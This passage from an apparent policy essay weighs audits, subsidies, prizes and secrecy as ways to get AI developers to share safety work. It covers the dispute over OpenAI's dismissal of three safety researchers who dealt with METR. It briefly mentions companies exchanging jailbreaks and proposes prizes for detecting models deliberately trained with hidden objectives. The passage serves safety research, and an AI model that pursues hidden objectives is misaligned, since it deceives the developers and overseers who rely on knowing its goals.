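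Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, and a stricter one might have attracted fewer signatures. But an audit with no published result and no end date gives rivals little evidence to act on. Audits could work among AI developers with changes, most urgently a common minimum of access for auditors and a published conclusion. Contracts that pay outsiders to test models need the same changes, because there too the payer may not want to know the results.

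### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside auditor depends on employees to explain what it sees, so a dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the company. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

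OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it denied that they were related to speaking out about safety.

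In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to a news site and any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Korbak said the company had told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit outside auditors' access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

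Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence. The strongest point in the company's favor is that information sharing depends on confidentiality. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks because they trust one another to keep them secret, and they would soon share less with a company that tolerated careless handling. If the researchers broke clear rules, dismissing them may have protected that sharing.

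The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right, though. Anyone an auditor questions now has to consider whether answering could end their career, and can't find out what the three did wrong. An auditor would hear less even if OpenAI never restricted the auditor's access. Companies that hire auditors should therefore write down in advance what staff may tell them, and protect anyone who stays within those limits. If a company dismisses someone who worked with an auditor, it should give its reasons in full to the independent board committee that the accord envisages.

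The incident also showed the limits of audits that happen only at the company's invitation. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy groups asked the administration for an independent investigation of the break-in, with outside auditors. A government investigator could question employees without the company's consent.

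### Money, threats and secrecy

Subsidies could work among AI developers if the funder can tell a safety test from ordinary product development, which is difficult inside a company that does both. Subsidizing outsiders is easier. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and Felstead's list includes shared computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers. Company researchers know the newest models best, so funding outsiders achieves little unless they have access to those models. A grant could include a place in a government institute's testing programme.

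A funder could train models with hidden objectives, as Anthropic did, and offer a prize to whoever finds them most reliably with a method that others can use. This goal is specific enough to judge, whereas a prize for "a safe model" would be too vague to award. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a winning method would still need trials on ordinary models.

Exclusive rights would not work for AI safety findings as they do for drugs. A drug company loses nothing when patients can't afford a rival's copy, but a developer that kept a safety method from its rivals would share the damage when one of their models failed. Without exclusivity, developers may need another reason to pay for developing such methods, and a prize or subsidy can provide one without leaving other models less safe.

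Steering fails for a similar reason. A navigation app can withhold results to get a driver to try the side road, because a bad trip does little harm. A regulator that hid a model's failures so that other companies would keep experimenting would lead them into dangers it knew about. Some secrecy is still justified to keep dangerous details from attackers, provided the developers who face the same risk get the warning.

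Threatening to stop experiments works badly for safety research too, because developers who stopped their own safety tests in response to a free-rider would endanger themselves and the public. They could instead exclude the free-rider from joint testing, or a government could refuse to buy its products. Without some such penalty, a developer could use everyone's findings and contribute none. Developers who exclude a company from joint testing should still warn it about flaws in its own models.

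A threat to resume racing might help sustain an agreement on pace if companies could verify that their rivals had slowed down. Some companies are at least willing to discuss such an agreement. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help build the tools for this with the US government and other developers. Its chief scientist and chief research officer signed the open letter. Stating a wish to cooperate is much easier than slowing down, and no tool yet lets one company confirm that another has slowed down.

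A deadline for ending testing would be a mistake, because every new model needs new tests. The accord instead sets dates by which companies must start safety work. These dates make it harder for a company to put the work off until a rival has done it, but a company in a hurry could meet all of them with a small team and an inexperienced auditor. Its rivals would find out only if the auditors' reports became public.
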